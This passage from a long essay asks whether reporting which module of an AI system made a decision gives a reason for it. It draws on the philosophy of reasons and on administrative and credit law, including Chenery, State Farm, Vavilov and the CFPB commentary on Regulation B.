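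The argument, applied to modules, is that engineers trained the constraint module to obey constraints, so obeying constraints is the purpose of its actions, and an action's purpose is a reason for it. A report that the constraint module acted therefore gives a reason. This reason would be general, as Schauer requires, and it could count in favour of an action, as Dancy requires. The report would even settle a question like the one about the vacuuming. If both of the Pac-Man agent's policies would have turned west, one to reach a dot and the other to spare a ghost, an observer could not tell the aim from the turn alone but could tell it from the module report.

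The argument works for the kettle, but learned modules are rarely as simple as a cut-out. A cut-out has one job, one trigger and one possible action, and nothing in the kettle is a reason against that action.

### What training leaves open

An engineer can confirm what a thermal cut-out is for by tracing how heat breaks the circuit. Training gives weaker assurance of a module's purpose, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the situations that came up, and several aims can fit the same behaviour. If a module learned to refuse fraudulent claims by training on old files in which most of the fraud came from one district, it may now refuse people because they live there.

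Knoks and Slavkovik criticize the Pac-Man agent's constraint policy for mixing game points with penalties. That mixture raises the prior question of whether the designers gave the module a definite purpose. Knoks and Slavkovik are willing to call the reward policy the "rational policy" because all its rewards belong to one domain, but the constraint policy fits neither morality nor self-interest. They do count the agent's non-moral goal as a strength of the design. But only the module for scoring points has a clear purpose, and the argument works only if the module that is supposed to keep the rules has one.

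Calling a reward function moral also says little about what the agent will do. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", a toy problem by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. The "true ethical utility function" awards 1 point for baking in one state of the world and 3 points for killing three people in the other. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this makes killing them the morally right thing to do in that second state, though they allow that the example may be deliberately comic. Someone who knew only that "the ethical module acted" could not tell whether the agent had baked a cake or killed three people.

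Engineers can produce better evidence of a module's purpose by giving each purpose a separate reward function, varying the training situations and testing the finished module. The measure that Loi and colleagues ask for would make the result public. A report of which module acted includes none of this evidence.

### One purpose, many actions

Even if the tests show that the module does nothing except serve its purpose, that purpose doesn't single out the action. Alvarez and Way exclude goals from motivating reasons because a goal, such as growing vegetables or becoming rich, isn't a consideration in the light of which someone acts. Some philosophers disagree, but even theories that tie reasons closely to goals distinguish the two. On one of these theories, a reason is a fact that helps explain why an action would achieve something the person wants. Ronnie wants to dance, and his reason for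 going to a party is that there will be dancing there. His wish to dance would fit many other outings. Similarly, a module's purpose favours one move over another only when combined with a fact about the situation, such as a ghost three squares to the east.

If an official in a benefits office refuses a claim and says only that "the fraud unit handled your file", the claimant can guess what the decision was about, because she knows what fraud units are for. But the unit's purpose is to separate false claims from honest ones, and it does that as much by clearing honest claims as by stopping false ones. Its purpose alone therefore gives no more reason to refuse her claim than to approve it. The unit may even have refused it for a reason unrelated to fraud, such as an unsigned form.

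Suppose the official tells her instead that the address on her claim belongs to a house that burned down in March. Reasons have three roles on a list that Knoks and Slavkovik take from the philosopher Daniel Whiting, and this fact can fill all of them:

- **Explaining.** It helps explain why the office ought to refuse the claim, which is a different matter from what made it refuse.
- **Justifying.** The office can cite it in defence of the refusal, to her or to an appeal body.
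- **Guiding.** The claimant can check whether she wrote the wrong house number, and the office can look for the same problem in other files.

It also commits the office, in Schauer's sense, to treating the next claim from a burnt-out house the same way unless something sets that claim apart. She learns little from the remark about the fraud unit except which department to call.

### Exchanging the labels

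Suppose a delivery robot's log calls its two modules "caution" and "speed", and an engineer swaps the names in the log without changing anything else. The robot still brakes at the same crossings, but the log entry for braking changes from "caution" to "speed". If the name gave the reason for braking, the swap would have changed the reason, even though everything in the robot that led to the braking stayed the same.

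Tuesday's log is wrong, as a defender of module reports will point out, because engineers trained that module for caution and relabeling it doesn't change how it was trained. But this means that the training history establishes the module's purpose, and someone who has only the log can't tell which day's labels are right.

The training history may not supply the reason either. Suppose two teams train a braking module, one to protect pedestrians and the other to protect fragile parcels, and happen to produce identical networks. Both modules brake in response to the same features of the camera image and would behave identically in every other situation. They differ only in what the teams wanted. So a purpose that comes from training is primarily the designers' reason for building the module. Parliament likewise had reasons for setting up a fraud unit, but those reasons don't show why the unit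 refused this claim.

### Considerations on the other side

Even when a purpose favours an action, other considerations may outweigh it. Knoks and Slavkovik capture this by distinguishing overall from contributory categories. Overall categories, such as "right" and "required", express the final assessment of an action. Being a reason for an action is contributory, because a reason counts towards that assessment without settling it. They favour systems that can explain the final assessment by the reasons that went into it.

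A module's purpose is at most part of the reason for what it did. In the Pac-Man agent, the router compared the two policies using a balance that a person had set. Someone who reads "constraint policy" learns which policy the router chose, but not what favored the other one or how close the comparison was.

Each module's reward also combines several considerations. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that agents trained in the usual way can't justify their decisions beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". That answer would fit anything a well-trained agent did. The reward is also a single number, whereas there are usually several reasons for and against an action, of different kinds, such as promises and harms. Once the designers have added these up, nobody can recover them from the total. Reporting that the constraint module acted narrows the answer to that module's rewards, but it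 doesn't show which considerations went into them.

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which keeps different reasons apart by having a separate reward function for each of several values. Its weakness is that it ranks the values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, but the standard view in philosophy is that the relative importance of such factors can reverse in other situations.

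A purpose can still be part of a full answer. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish the question of why an action is right overall from the question of why some fact is a reason for it. The burnt-out house helps answer the first question, why the office should refuse the claim. If the claimant asks why her address should matter, the official can explain that false addresses are a common sign of fraud, which the unit exists to prevent. The unit's purpose helps explain why the fact counts against her, but the official has to state the fact first.

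### What people have to explain

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms often set a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. Credit officers rely heavily on how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds. Prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses were credible. Nobody requires these people to describe the neural mechanisms behind their decisions, and they couldn't if asked.

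Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that behaviour can be explained at the level of physics, of design, or of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she spent too much last week and is saving for a home, and a catalogue of her brain states would not help. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithmic decisions should resemble the one about Mary's budget, and that a system's "innards" are usually the wrong place to look for them. In their car insurance examples, an insurer might list how strongly age and night driving affected a quote, or tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she did 10% or less of her driving at night.

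This is a good defence against a demand to publish every weight in module B, but it doesn't support using a module report as an explanation, because that report also describes the system's internal workings. An official who told a claimant "my left temporal lobe dealt with your claim" might be telling the truth but wouldn't be giving a reason. We ask people what counted for and against a decision, not which part of the brain acted. If the same standard applies to machines, a lender can keep B's weights private but must still tell the applicant which considerations counted against her.

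A goal explains a particular action only together with a belief, so "constraint module" gives at most part of a reason, even though it names a goal and "temporal lobe" does not. The explanation of Mary's evening has both parts, as Davidson's primary reasons do. Her wish to buy a home would equally explain cycling to work or skipping lunch. It explains what she did on Saturday night only together with her belief that she spent too much last week.

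People sometimes accept an explanation that gives no real reason. Zerilli and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone go ahead of them if the person added "because I have to make copies" than if the person gave no explanation. "Because module B handled it" might satisfy some applicants in the same way, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that they have received a reason.

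The reason a person gives for a decision may not be what produced it, a fault that module reports lack. Schauer describes the widely held view that judges often reach an outcome first and look for legal support afterwards, so the written opinion defends the decision without reporting how the judge reached it. A module report accurately describes the process but doesn't defend the decision, whereas the judge's reason commits the court and gives the losing side something to dispute. But the judge's reason can also hide the consideration that decided the case, which is a good argument for keeping an accurate record of the process as well.

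Other philosophers would ask more of machines than of people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts that some cases require explanations deeper than beliefs and desires. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of a vegan lunch. If the person serving it says it seemed the right choice, we may well be satisfied, but we would be slower to trust the same answer from a machine. If machines were held to a higher standard, a report of which module acted would fall even further short of it.

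The shortfall matters most when a person has to answer for a decision that a system recommended. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* that the person making such a decision needs an explanation of the recommendation to be responsible for it, and that explanations in terms of reasons are especially suitable. They focus on a case in which the person and the system disagree. In the benefits office, this might be a caseworker who intends to pay a claim that the system recommends refusing. If she learns only that the fraud module produced the recommendation, she can't tell whether the module responded to something she missed or made a mistake, so either deferring to it or overruling it would be a guess.

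Philosophers disagree about whether the system itself could have a reason for its recommendation. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that we use such systems because they work so well for us. The caseworker doesn't have to settle this disagreement. Once she knows the recommendation depended on a burnt-out house, she can ring the claimant and ask about the address.

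## What administrative law expects of a statement of reasons

A caseworker who learns that a recommendation was made because of a burnt-out house can give the claimant that reason, and for many decisions the law requires her office to do so. Judges have worked out over decades what such a statement of reasons must contain. Their cases concerned decisions by human officials about matters such as seat belts, a census form and a mobile home in the Green Belt, but most of the requirements don't depend on who or what made the decision.

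To apply their tests to a module report, suppose a city's licensing software has several modules, including one the engineers call "risk". A woman applies for a permit to run a food stall. The city sends her a notice with one sentence about the outcome: "Your permit was refused by the risk module." We can assume this is true.

### What the duty is for

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, list four purposes of giving reasons in law: making decisions better and more just, giving people due process, respecting human agency, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that software-generated explanations given to the people affected serve the last purpose well and the other three poorly or not at all. They were mainly thinking of tools that estimate which inputs mattered most to a prediction. A module report is simpler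 and more reliable than that, so it should be assessed separately.

An official who knows she will have to explain a refusal tends to take more care over it, and she may drop one she can't defend. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think this effect largely disappears when software decides, because an algorithm doesn't worry about its reputation or about losing on appeal. They suspect any pressure on the designers is weak. The food stall notice puts even less pressure on anyone than most explanations would. The router records "risk module" automatically, whether the refusal is sensible or absurd, so nobody at the city has to look at the application again to write the notice.

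Due process includes the chance to challenge a decision. Reasons allow someone to prepare a rebuttal and judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and they leave a record for the reviewing court. The notice has some use as a record, because a lawyer who knows that the risk module acted can ask the city for that module's test results instead of everything it holds on the software. But the stallholder can't prepare a rebuttal, because she doesn't know whether to send a gas safety certificate, a new plan of the pitch, or proof that an unpaid fine belongs to someone with the same name.

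Giving reasons also treats the person as someone who can understand a decision and criticize it, which may matter most when she has no right of appeal. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". The city's notice gives her no reasons to agree or disagree with. It does show her some respect by being candid about the software, when another authority might have had an official sign the decision without mentioning it.

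The last function of reasons is to support authority. People accept decisions more readily when given reasons, and the words "risk module" may well have this effect because they suggest expertise and caution. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find this effect worrying in machine explanations generally. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer system that offered an empty justification, much as people in the photocopier queue did. Reasons also support authority in a more respectable way, by guiding other people. The notice doesn't provide this guidance, since another stallholder who reads it won't learn what to change before applying.

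### The real reasons

A permit office could send the stallholder a letter giving detailed reasons that had nothing to do with why it refused her. Courts in several countries would object to such a letter, even if the reasons in it were good.

Under the leading American rule, a court judges an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The rule comes from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility company's managers had bought preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganize the company. The Commission refused to let those shares convert into stock of the new company on the same terms as everyone else's, citing principles that courts had laid down for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no principle that stopped managers from buying shares merely because they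 were managers. The Commission also argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified the order, but the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it acted.

The Commission then reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its experience and the statute, and the Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Whether the same treatment of the same shares was lawful therefore depended on the Commission's reason for it. Courts are less strict with Congress and lower courts. As Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, they regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court can affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason.

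An agency can also give a reason that was not its real one. The U.S. Secretary of Commerce said the 2020 census should ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that he had taken steps to add the question within a week of taking office, with no concern for that Act. His staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before settling on the voting rights explanation. The Court held that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". A summary of the case by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) described the Secretary's rationale as "reasonable and reasonably explained" but contrived.

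In other legal systems, the issue often arises when an authority explains its decision only after someone sues. For *Case 2* (Zußner, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lawyers from eleven legal systems answered the same hypothetical case. A Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk, an AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses her, saying only that a licence "would be contrary to the public interest". Anthony, who wrote the United Kingdom's answer, explains that the orthodox rule requires the decision-maker's own reasons from the time of the decision. Later evidence may clarify those reasons but may not change the basis of the decision. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, German law lets an authority supply missing reasons later, but only considerations that it actually took into account.

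In *Wingfoot Australia Partners v Kocak* (2013), the High Court of Australia held that a panel of doctors who had given an opinion on a worker's neck injury had to set out the actual path of reasoning that led to that opinion. The panel did not have to explain why it had not reached a different opinion, even one that other doctors held. People usually want an explanation of why a decision went one way rather than another. The court required less than that, but it put great weight on the panel giving its real reasoning.

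A module report can help show that a stated reason is false, because the router's log is created at the time of the decision and nobody writes it with a lawsuit in mind. If the city later told a court that it had refused the stall on hygiene grounds, but the log showed that the hygiene module never ran, the stallholder would have evidence much like the evidence that defeated the census question. The log still might not show why the city refused the stall.

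### Reasons that are good enough

Suppose the city discloses its real reason, which is that the stallholder's surname begins with a K. That reason is not contrived, but no court would accept it.

In 1977 the U.S. Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. By 1981 carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and occupants would be able to detach most of them easily. The department's traffic safety agency dropped the rule after concluding that it might bring little benefit at a cost of roughly $1 billion. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not explained itself adequately. Justice White wrote that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency had not considered requiring airbags, which would have avoided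 the problem of detachable belts.

*State Farm* also lists ways an explanation can fail. An agency may have relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or contradicted its own evidence. Review is otherwise narrow, and judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. They will uphold a poorly explained decision "if the agency's path may reasonably be discerned". But the Supreme Court had already said in the second *Chenery* case that a court should not have "to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action".

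English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes impose one on many decisions and judges have extended it to others. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, quote a 2017 judgment in which Lord Justice Elias said the common law was moving towards generally requiring authorities to give reasons unless they can justify not doing so. Where the duty applies, the usual test comes from *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case. Lord Brown said that reasons can be short but must be intelligible and adequate, so that a reader can tell why the matter was decided as it was and what the decision-maker concluded on the main issues in dispute. Someone who challenges a decision for inadequate reasons must also show that the inadequacy caused them substantial prejudice.

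The Supreme Court of Canada expects administrative decisions to be justified, transparent and intelligible. In *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies. The court held that where the law requires reasons, the reasons themselves have to justify the outcome, even if the outcome is defensible. The official had not addressed strong arguments against her reading of the statute, and the man kept his citizenship. In *Wingfoot*, likewise, the path of reasoning had to be detailed enough for a court to see whether it contained an error of law.

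Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes this duty part of a right to good administration. Both apply to the EU's own institutions. Parona, in the EU answer about Ms Tramp, explains that reasons should let people work out whether a decision may be invalid and whether to challenge it. They need not cover every relevant point of fact and law.

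### The permit notice

These tests require reasons to be both real and good enough. The table applies them to the city's notice as if each country's law governed it.

| Test | What the notice supplies |
|---|---|
| *Chenery*: the grounds on which the authority acted | A true statement of which module acted, but no ground |
| *Department of Commerce*: a genuine justification | Nothing contrived, but no justification either |
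| *State Farm*: a rational connection between facts and choice | The choice, without any facts |
| *Porter*: conclusions on the main disputed issues | No sign of what the issues were |
| *Vavilov*: justification, transparency and intelligibility | Some transparency about the use of software, but no reasoning to follow |
| *Wingfoot*: the actual path of reasoning | The place where the path ended |
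| Articles 296 and 41: enough to decide whether to challenge | No considerations of fact or law |

The notice contains nothing false, and it partly meets the demand for real reasons by identifying where the refusal came from. It doesn't meet any of the demand for good enough reasons. In the first *Chenery* case, the Commission had relied heavily on the point that the managers were fiduciaries, people who must act in others' interests. The Supreme Court agreed that they were, but replied that calling someone a fiduciary "only begins analysis", and asked what they owed, to whom, and how they had failed. Naming the risk module similarly leaves open what risk it assessed, to whom, and what about this stall made the risk too high.

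Wang describes a 2021 ruling by the high court of Zhejiang province, China, about a licence to sell bottled gas. The housing bureau of the city of Yuyao repeatedly stressed that liquefied petroleum gas is flammable, explosive and toxic, and that the bureau had to keep its standards high. The court accepted that such businesses are hard to supervise, but the bureau had produced no evidence that this application fell short of the legal conditions. Reporting only that an AI system's "risk module" acted gives even less information than the bureau did, because it doesn't name the hazard.

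The city's best defence is the allowance in *State Farm* for a path that a court can discern. Suppose the risk module only refuses pitches within five metres of a fire exit, the city has published this rule, and the stallholder's own plan shows a pitch three metres away. A judge could then work out the reason from the module's name and the file. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, similarly accepts that some decisions are too simple to need much explanation, such as a ticket for a driver filmed going through a red light. But in these cases the explanation comes from the published rule and the plan, or from the film. If the module weighs forty features of an application, a judge won't be able to discern the path from its name and the file.

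The authority told Ms Tramp a little more than the city told the stallholder, but the lawyers who discussed her case still found it too little. Parona thinks that merely citing the program's negative opinion would fail even the relaxed EU standard. Zußner says that under Austrian law Ms Tramp must be able to understand the factors behind the refusal, though not the source code. Verboeket and van den Brink write that a Dutch authority would have to disclose the data specific to her case as well as the program's result, so that she could contest that data. German law currently bars fully automated decisions that involve discretion, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that if it allowed them, the authority would still have to explain the program's logic and the factors that determined her result.

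Parona expects EU judges to reject reasons that an authority gives only after it has been sued. Dutch judges can give an authority time to correct its reasoning during the case. They may then annul the refusal but leave its effects in place, so the stallholder could win and still have no permit. Wherever the law allows such a correction, the city must first find out why the module refused her. In the hypothetical Germany that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe, a court that attributed the missing reasons to an opaque algorithm would forbid the authority to use that algorithm for the new decision.

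An easier fix would be to have a language model write a longer letter. The letter could mention crowding, gas bottles and the width of the pavement, and on its face it might satisfy *State Farm*. But unless someone had checked that these factors affected the risk module's output, the city would be in the Secretary of Commerce's position, offering a reasonable explanation that wasn't the real one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warned in 2023 that language models could already produce convincing explanations for wrong answers.

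Pasquale objects to generated reasons even when a person approves them. He discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google cloud service draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would check and sign each ruling, and the department expected the work on each to fall from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale thinks many decisions need human reasoners as well as reasons. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had read only a summary of the representations he had to consider. Justice Burchett held that the minister had "to apply his own mind to the issues". That duty came from a particular statute, and Pasquale acknowledges that American courts emphasize explanation instead. Where a similar duty exists, though, a module report would be damaging evidence against the city, because it suggests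 that no official considered the application.

### Rulings on automated tools

Judges have so far ruled on few automated tools and have mostly applied the ordinary tests. The Dutch Council of State did so in 2017 in a case about AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on nature reserves. It held that an authority must fully and promptly disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the result, without waiting for a request. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the state had revealed too little about how it worked.

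Courts have been more willing to accept simple tools. In December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court accepted the automated handling of forestry notifications in Estonia. According to Nyman-Metcalf, the system only checked whether each notification complied with the rules, exercised no discretion, and passed problem cases to a person. The court added that it would have sided with the complainants if they had shown that the system missed a case it should have referred. Also in 2022, an Italian court accepted an explanatory note so long as it stated the parameters behind the decision and let applicants understand the decision's factual assumptions and legal reasons.

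Some judges have given little weight to the use of software in a decision. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), the Federal Court reviewed a work permit refusal that software had helped to prepare, and asked whether the officer's decision was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had played a part. In April 2024, Spain's National High Court described a computer application as simply a tool, and said that an official act is lawful because it complies with the law, not because of the program used. On this view, naming the software does not help an authority justify a refusal, which must be defensible on its merits, just as it would be if an official had reached it without software.

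The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity. A transparency group called Civio had asked for its source code. The National High Court refused, citing intellectual property and security, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in September 2025 and granted access. This was a major victory for people who want to audit public software, but it does less for someone who wants to know why she didn't get the discount. Code can be too hard to read to explain a decision, much as a module's name can be too short. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer agree with earlier scholars that disclosing code is probably "neither necessary nor sufficient" for giving reasons.

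### Reasons for the system or reasons for the decision

Scholars disagree about whether an authority can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining the system rather than the individual result. Systemic reasons explain why the authority built a tool as it did and why people should trust it, while case-specific reasons explain why a particular stallholder didn't get a permit.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr give the best-known defence of systemic reasons in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They argue that an American agency can generally satisfy the law by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning, and by showing that it works as intended, without tracing how it reached each result. A related argument is that agencies have always relied on rules, guidance and internal procedures to keep thousands of decisions consistent, so critics are wrong to compare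 algorithms with an imaginary official who considers every case afresh. On this view, if we accept decisions that follow a general policy, we should accept decisions that follow a well-tested algorithm.

The comparison with policies is a good one, but it does little to justify inscrutable systems. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) discusses a 1960 rule that barred American airline pilots from flying once they turned sixty, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many healthy pilots, but a pilot who lost his job under it knew which fact about him had mattered and why the regulators thought it relevant, and he could argue on both points. Bell doubts we would accept a rule based on a correlation that makes no intuitive sense, such as one between the fruit people buy for breakfast and the shoes they like, even if it predicted well.

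Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue against systemic reasons with the example of an administrator who rejects a man's claim for benefits. She describes when she was appointed, by whom and under which laws, and shows that she takes care to avoid bias, but she won't explain the rejection. Her answer may be accurate and informative, but it justifies only the arrangements around the decision. The claimant wanted to know why the state had used its power against him in particular. By this comparison, the food stall notice is worse than the administrator's answer, because it gives only the equivalent of her name and leaves out her appointment and precautions.

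A defender can reply that agencies sometimes act properly on second-order reasons, which are reasons for relying on a judgment or procedure without settling the merits directly. For example, an agency facing real uncertainty can say that it had to choose quickly. "This algorithm is more accurate than our staff" looks like a reason of the same kind. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that second-order reasons are acceptable under uncertainty because the ordinary reasons no longer settle the matter. When an algorithm rates one outcome as much more likely than another, something about the case has produced that rating, so the agency is acting on considerations that it doesn't disclose. They accept that greater accuracy or speed may justify this, and they don't object to systems whose predictions people can check or explain. They also think an official could more easily justify relying on an algorithm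 if the statute expressly told her to use one, which most statutes don't.

How much case-specific reasons matter depends on the decision. Agencies have always had wide discretion over whom to investigate, and Bell notes that the law doesn't generally count the burden of an investigation as a harm. If the city used its risk module only to choose which food stalls to inspect next month, a published account of the module's purpose, design and error rates would probably be enough, since the inspector would still have to find something wrong. The argument for case-specific reasons is much stronger for a refusal, which ends the matter unless the stallholder can contest it.

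Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, takes a position between the two sides. She points out that large decision systems divide the work among people who set the goals, people who turn them into criteria, and people who apply the criteria, and that all of them need explanations from one another. Information about a tool's design, function and use can do much of what explanation has traditionally done when agencies make rules. But if nobody can follow the tool's criteria, it is harder to tell whether they suit unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to work together. Suppose our stallholder sells soup from a moored boat. If the city tells her that her vehicle has no rear door, she can point out the mistake at once, and the people who wrote the criteria learn that they forgot about boats. If the city told her only that the "risk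 module" had acted, neither she nor they would discover the mistake.

Even if Coglianese and Lehr are right, the notice is inadequate because it hints at the module's purpose but omits its design, functioning and any evidence that it works. The city could fix this by publishing a good description of the module once and referring to it in every notice. That solution is less certain to satisfy European law. Fink and Finck (2022) conclude in *Reasoned A(I)dministration* that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point for EU bodies that rely on AI but leaves several aspects unclear. In their view, neither the data protection rules for those bodies nor the AI Act, then a draft, filled the gaps.

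## What the rules on automated and credit decisions require

Judges developed the general duty to give reasons in cases about individual officials, and it doesn't settle how to treat a decision that passes through several components. The rules on automated and credit decisions address this more directly. American lenders have long had to work out which stage of a credit check led to a rejection, because the reasons they give the applicant must come from that stage. European, French and some American state rules now also require organisations to describe what their software contributed to a decision. A lender can't follow some of these rules without knowing which component acted, but naming the component is rarely enough to satisfy them.

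### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give her specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to receive them.

Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to indicate "the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The term "adverse action" covers refusals and some other unfavourable decisions. Citing only the lender's "internal standards or policies", or reporting only that the applicant failed "to achieve a qualifying score", is expressly insufficient.

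It would usually be true to tell an applicant that she failed to achieve a qualifying score, or that "Module B refused your application." If a lender's software refuses everyone below 620 points and she gets 590, her score did cause the refusal. But she already knew from the refusal that she had fallen short of some standard. Naming Module B is uninformative for the same reason. The module contains the lender's standards and applies them to her, so she learns only that the lender has more than one set.

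The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must match the factors it actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. It must write "age of automobile" if that was a reason, even though the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender can choose how many reasons to give, but the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

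This standard is lower than the one philosophers set for a contrastive explanation. Even so, "length of residence" refers to a fact about the applicant that she can check and perhaps correct, while "module B" does not.

The commentary also covers a disclosure that closely resembles a module report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender to disclose that it relied on a credit report. That disclosure truthfully describes the process and roughly where the reasons came from, but it doesn't count as a statement of reasons under Regulation B. If the lender refused credit because the report showed overdue debts, the lender has to name the overdue debts. Even a list of the main factors that lowered the applicant's credit score isn't enough, presumably because the lender may have considered other things besides the score.

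A module's name can satisfy the rule in one situation, when it states the factor behind an automatic refusal. A lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy or is under age must disclose that specific factor. If one of its modules only checks for bankruptcies, a notice reading "Refused by the bankruptcy check" tells the applicant the factor. A notice reading "Refused by module 7" would not comply, even if the module ran the same check.

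### The component that the applicant failed

The commentary distinguishes two ways of assessing credit. A scoring system gives points for fixed factors, such as income or years at an address. In a judgmental system, a person reviews the applicant's record and decides. Many lenders use both in turn. Under the CFPB comment on these combined systems, the lender's reasons "must come from the component of the system that the applicant failed". This is closer to requiring a module report than anything else in American credit law.

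The comment covers three routes to a refusal:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The scoring stage refused the application | The factors that the system scored |
| The application passed the scoring stage, but a person then refused it | The factors that the person reviewed, even if the scoring stage also considered them |
| The score fell in a "gray band" between refusal and approval, and a person then refused the application | Both components |

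The same principles apply when the human review comes first.

The second route shows why a lender needs to keep track of which component refused an applicant. Suppose an applicant has large debts and has changed jobs often. The scoring system takes points off for both but passes her, and a loan officer then refuses her because of the job changes. If the lender looked only at her score sheet, it might tell her that the main reason was her debts, because they lost her the most points. This would be wrong, since she passed the scoring stage. The lender has to give the job changes as the reason, and it needs a record of who or what refused her to know that.

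When an applicant in the gray band is denied, neither the score nor the human review alone decided the outcome. A better score would have led to approval without human review, and a more favourable review would have led to approval despite the score. Requiring reasons from both therefore makes sense, and the suggested limit of four reasons applies to the combined total.

Attribution therefore has a legal use in helping the lender find the reasons. The comment doesn't require the notice to name the component, and a notice that did only that, such as "You failed the scoring stage", would be almost identical to a statement that is insufficient under section 1002.9(b)(2).

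The lender also needs the attribution to choose among the factors. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a comparison group. In one method the group is applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and in the other it is all applicants. If the applicant received *s* points for a factor and the group averaged *m*, the shortfall is *m* − *s*, and the lender gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons. A lender can use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

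The choice of group can change the answer. Suppose our applicant gets 20 points for savings and 30 for length of residence. If people who barely passed averaged 25 and 45, her shortfalls are 5 and 15, and her main problem is length of residence. If all applicants averaged 50 and 50, the shortfalls are 30 and 20, and her main problem is savings. Either answer would be acceptable, but the averages should come from the module that scored her, because module A might award 10 points for a history that earns 40 from module B. From a module report, the lender knows which averages to use.

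The comment was written for stages that follow one another, and it is harder to apply to a router that sends each application to one of several parallel modules. Suppose a router sends all self-employed people to module B, which doesn't use self-employment as a factor. Module B refuses our self-employed applicant, but module A would have approved her on the same figures. If the lender lists only B's factors, it will leave out her self-employment, which made the difference.

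Two parts of the commentary support the applicant, although the lender could defend this list by pointing out that she failed only B. In a scoring system, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, and a router that sorts people by employment is arguably part of that system. The rule on the gray band helps her more. A score in that band, like a router, only determines which stage comes next, yet the lender must still draw some of its reasons from the scoring component. By analogy, a router's factors should count when the routing helped to decide the outcome. The commentary doesn't mention routers, so this isn't a settled rule.

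Regulation B also requires attribution when a broker submits one application to several lenders. The lenders can send a single notice of refusal, but if it gives reasons, it must make clear which lender had which reasons. If the notice listed the lenders without giving reasons, the applicant would only have a right to ask for the reasons.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

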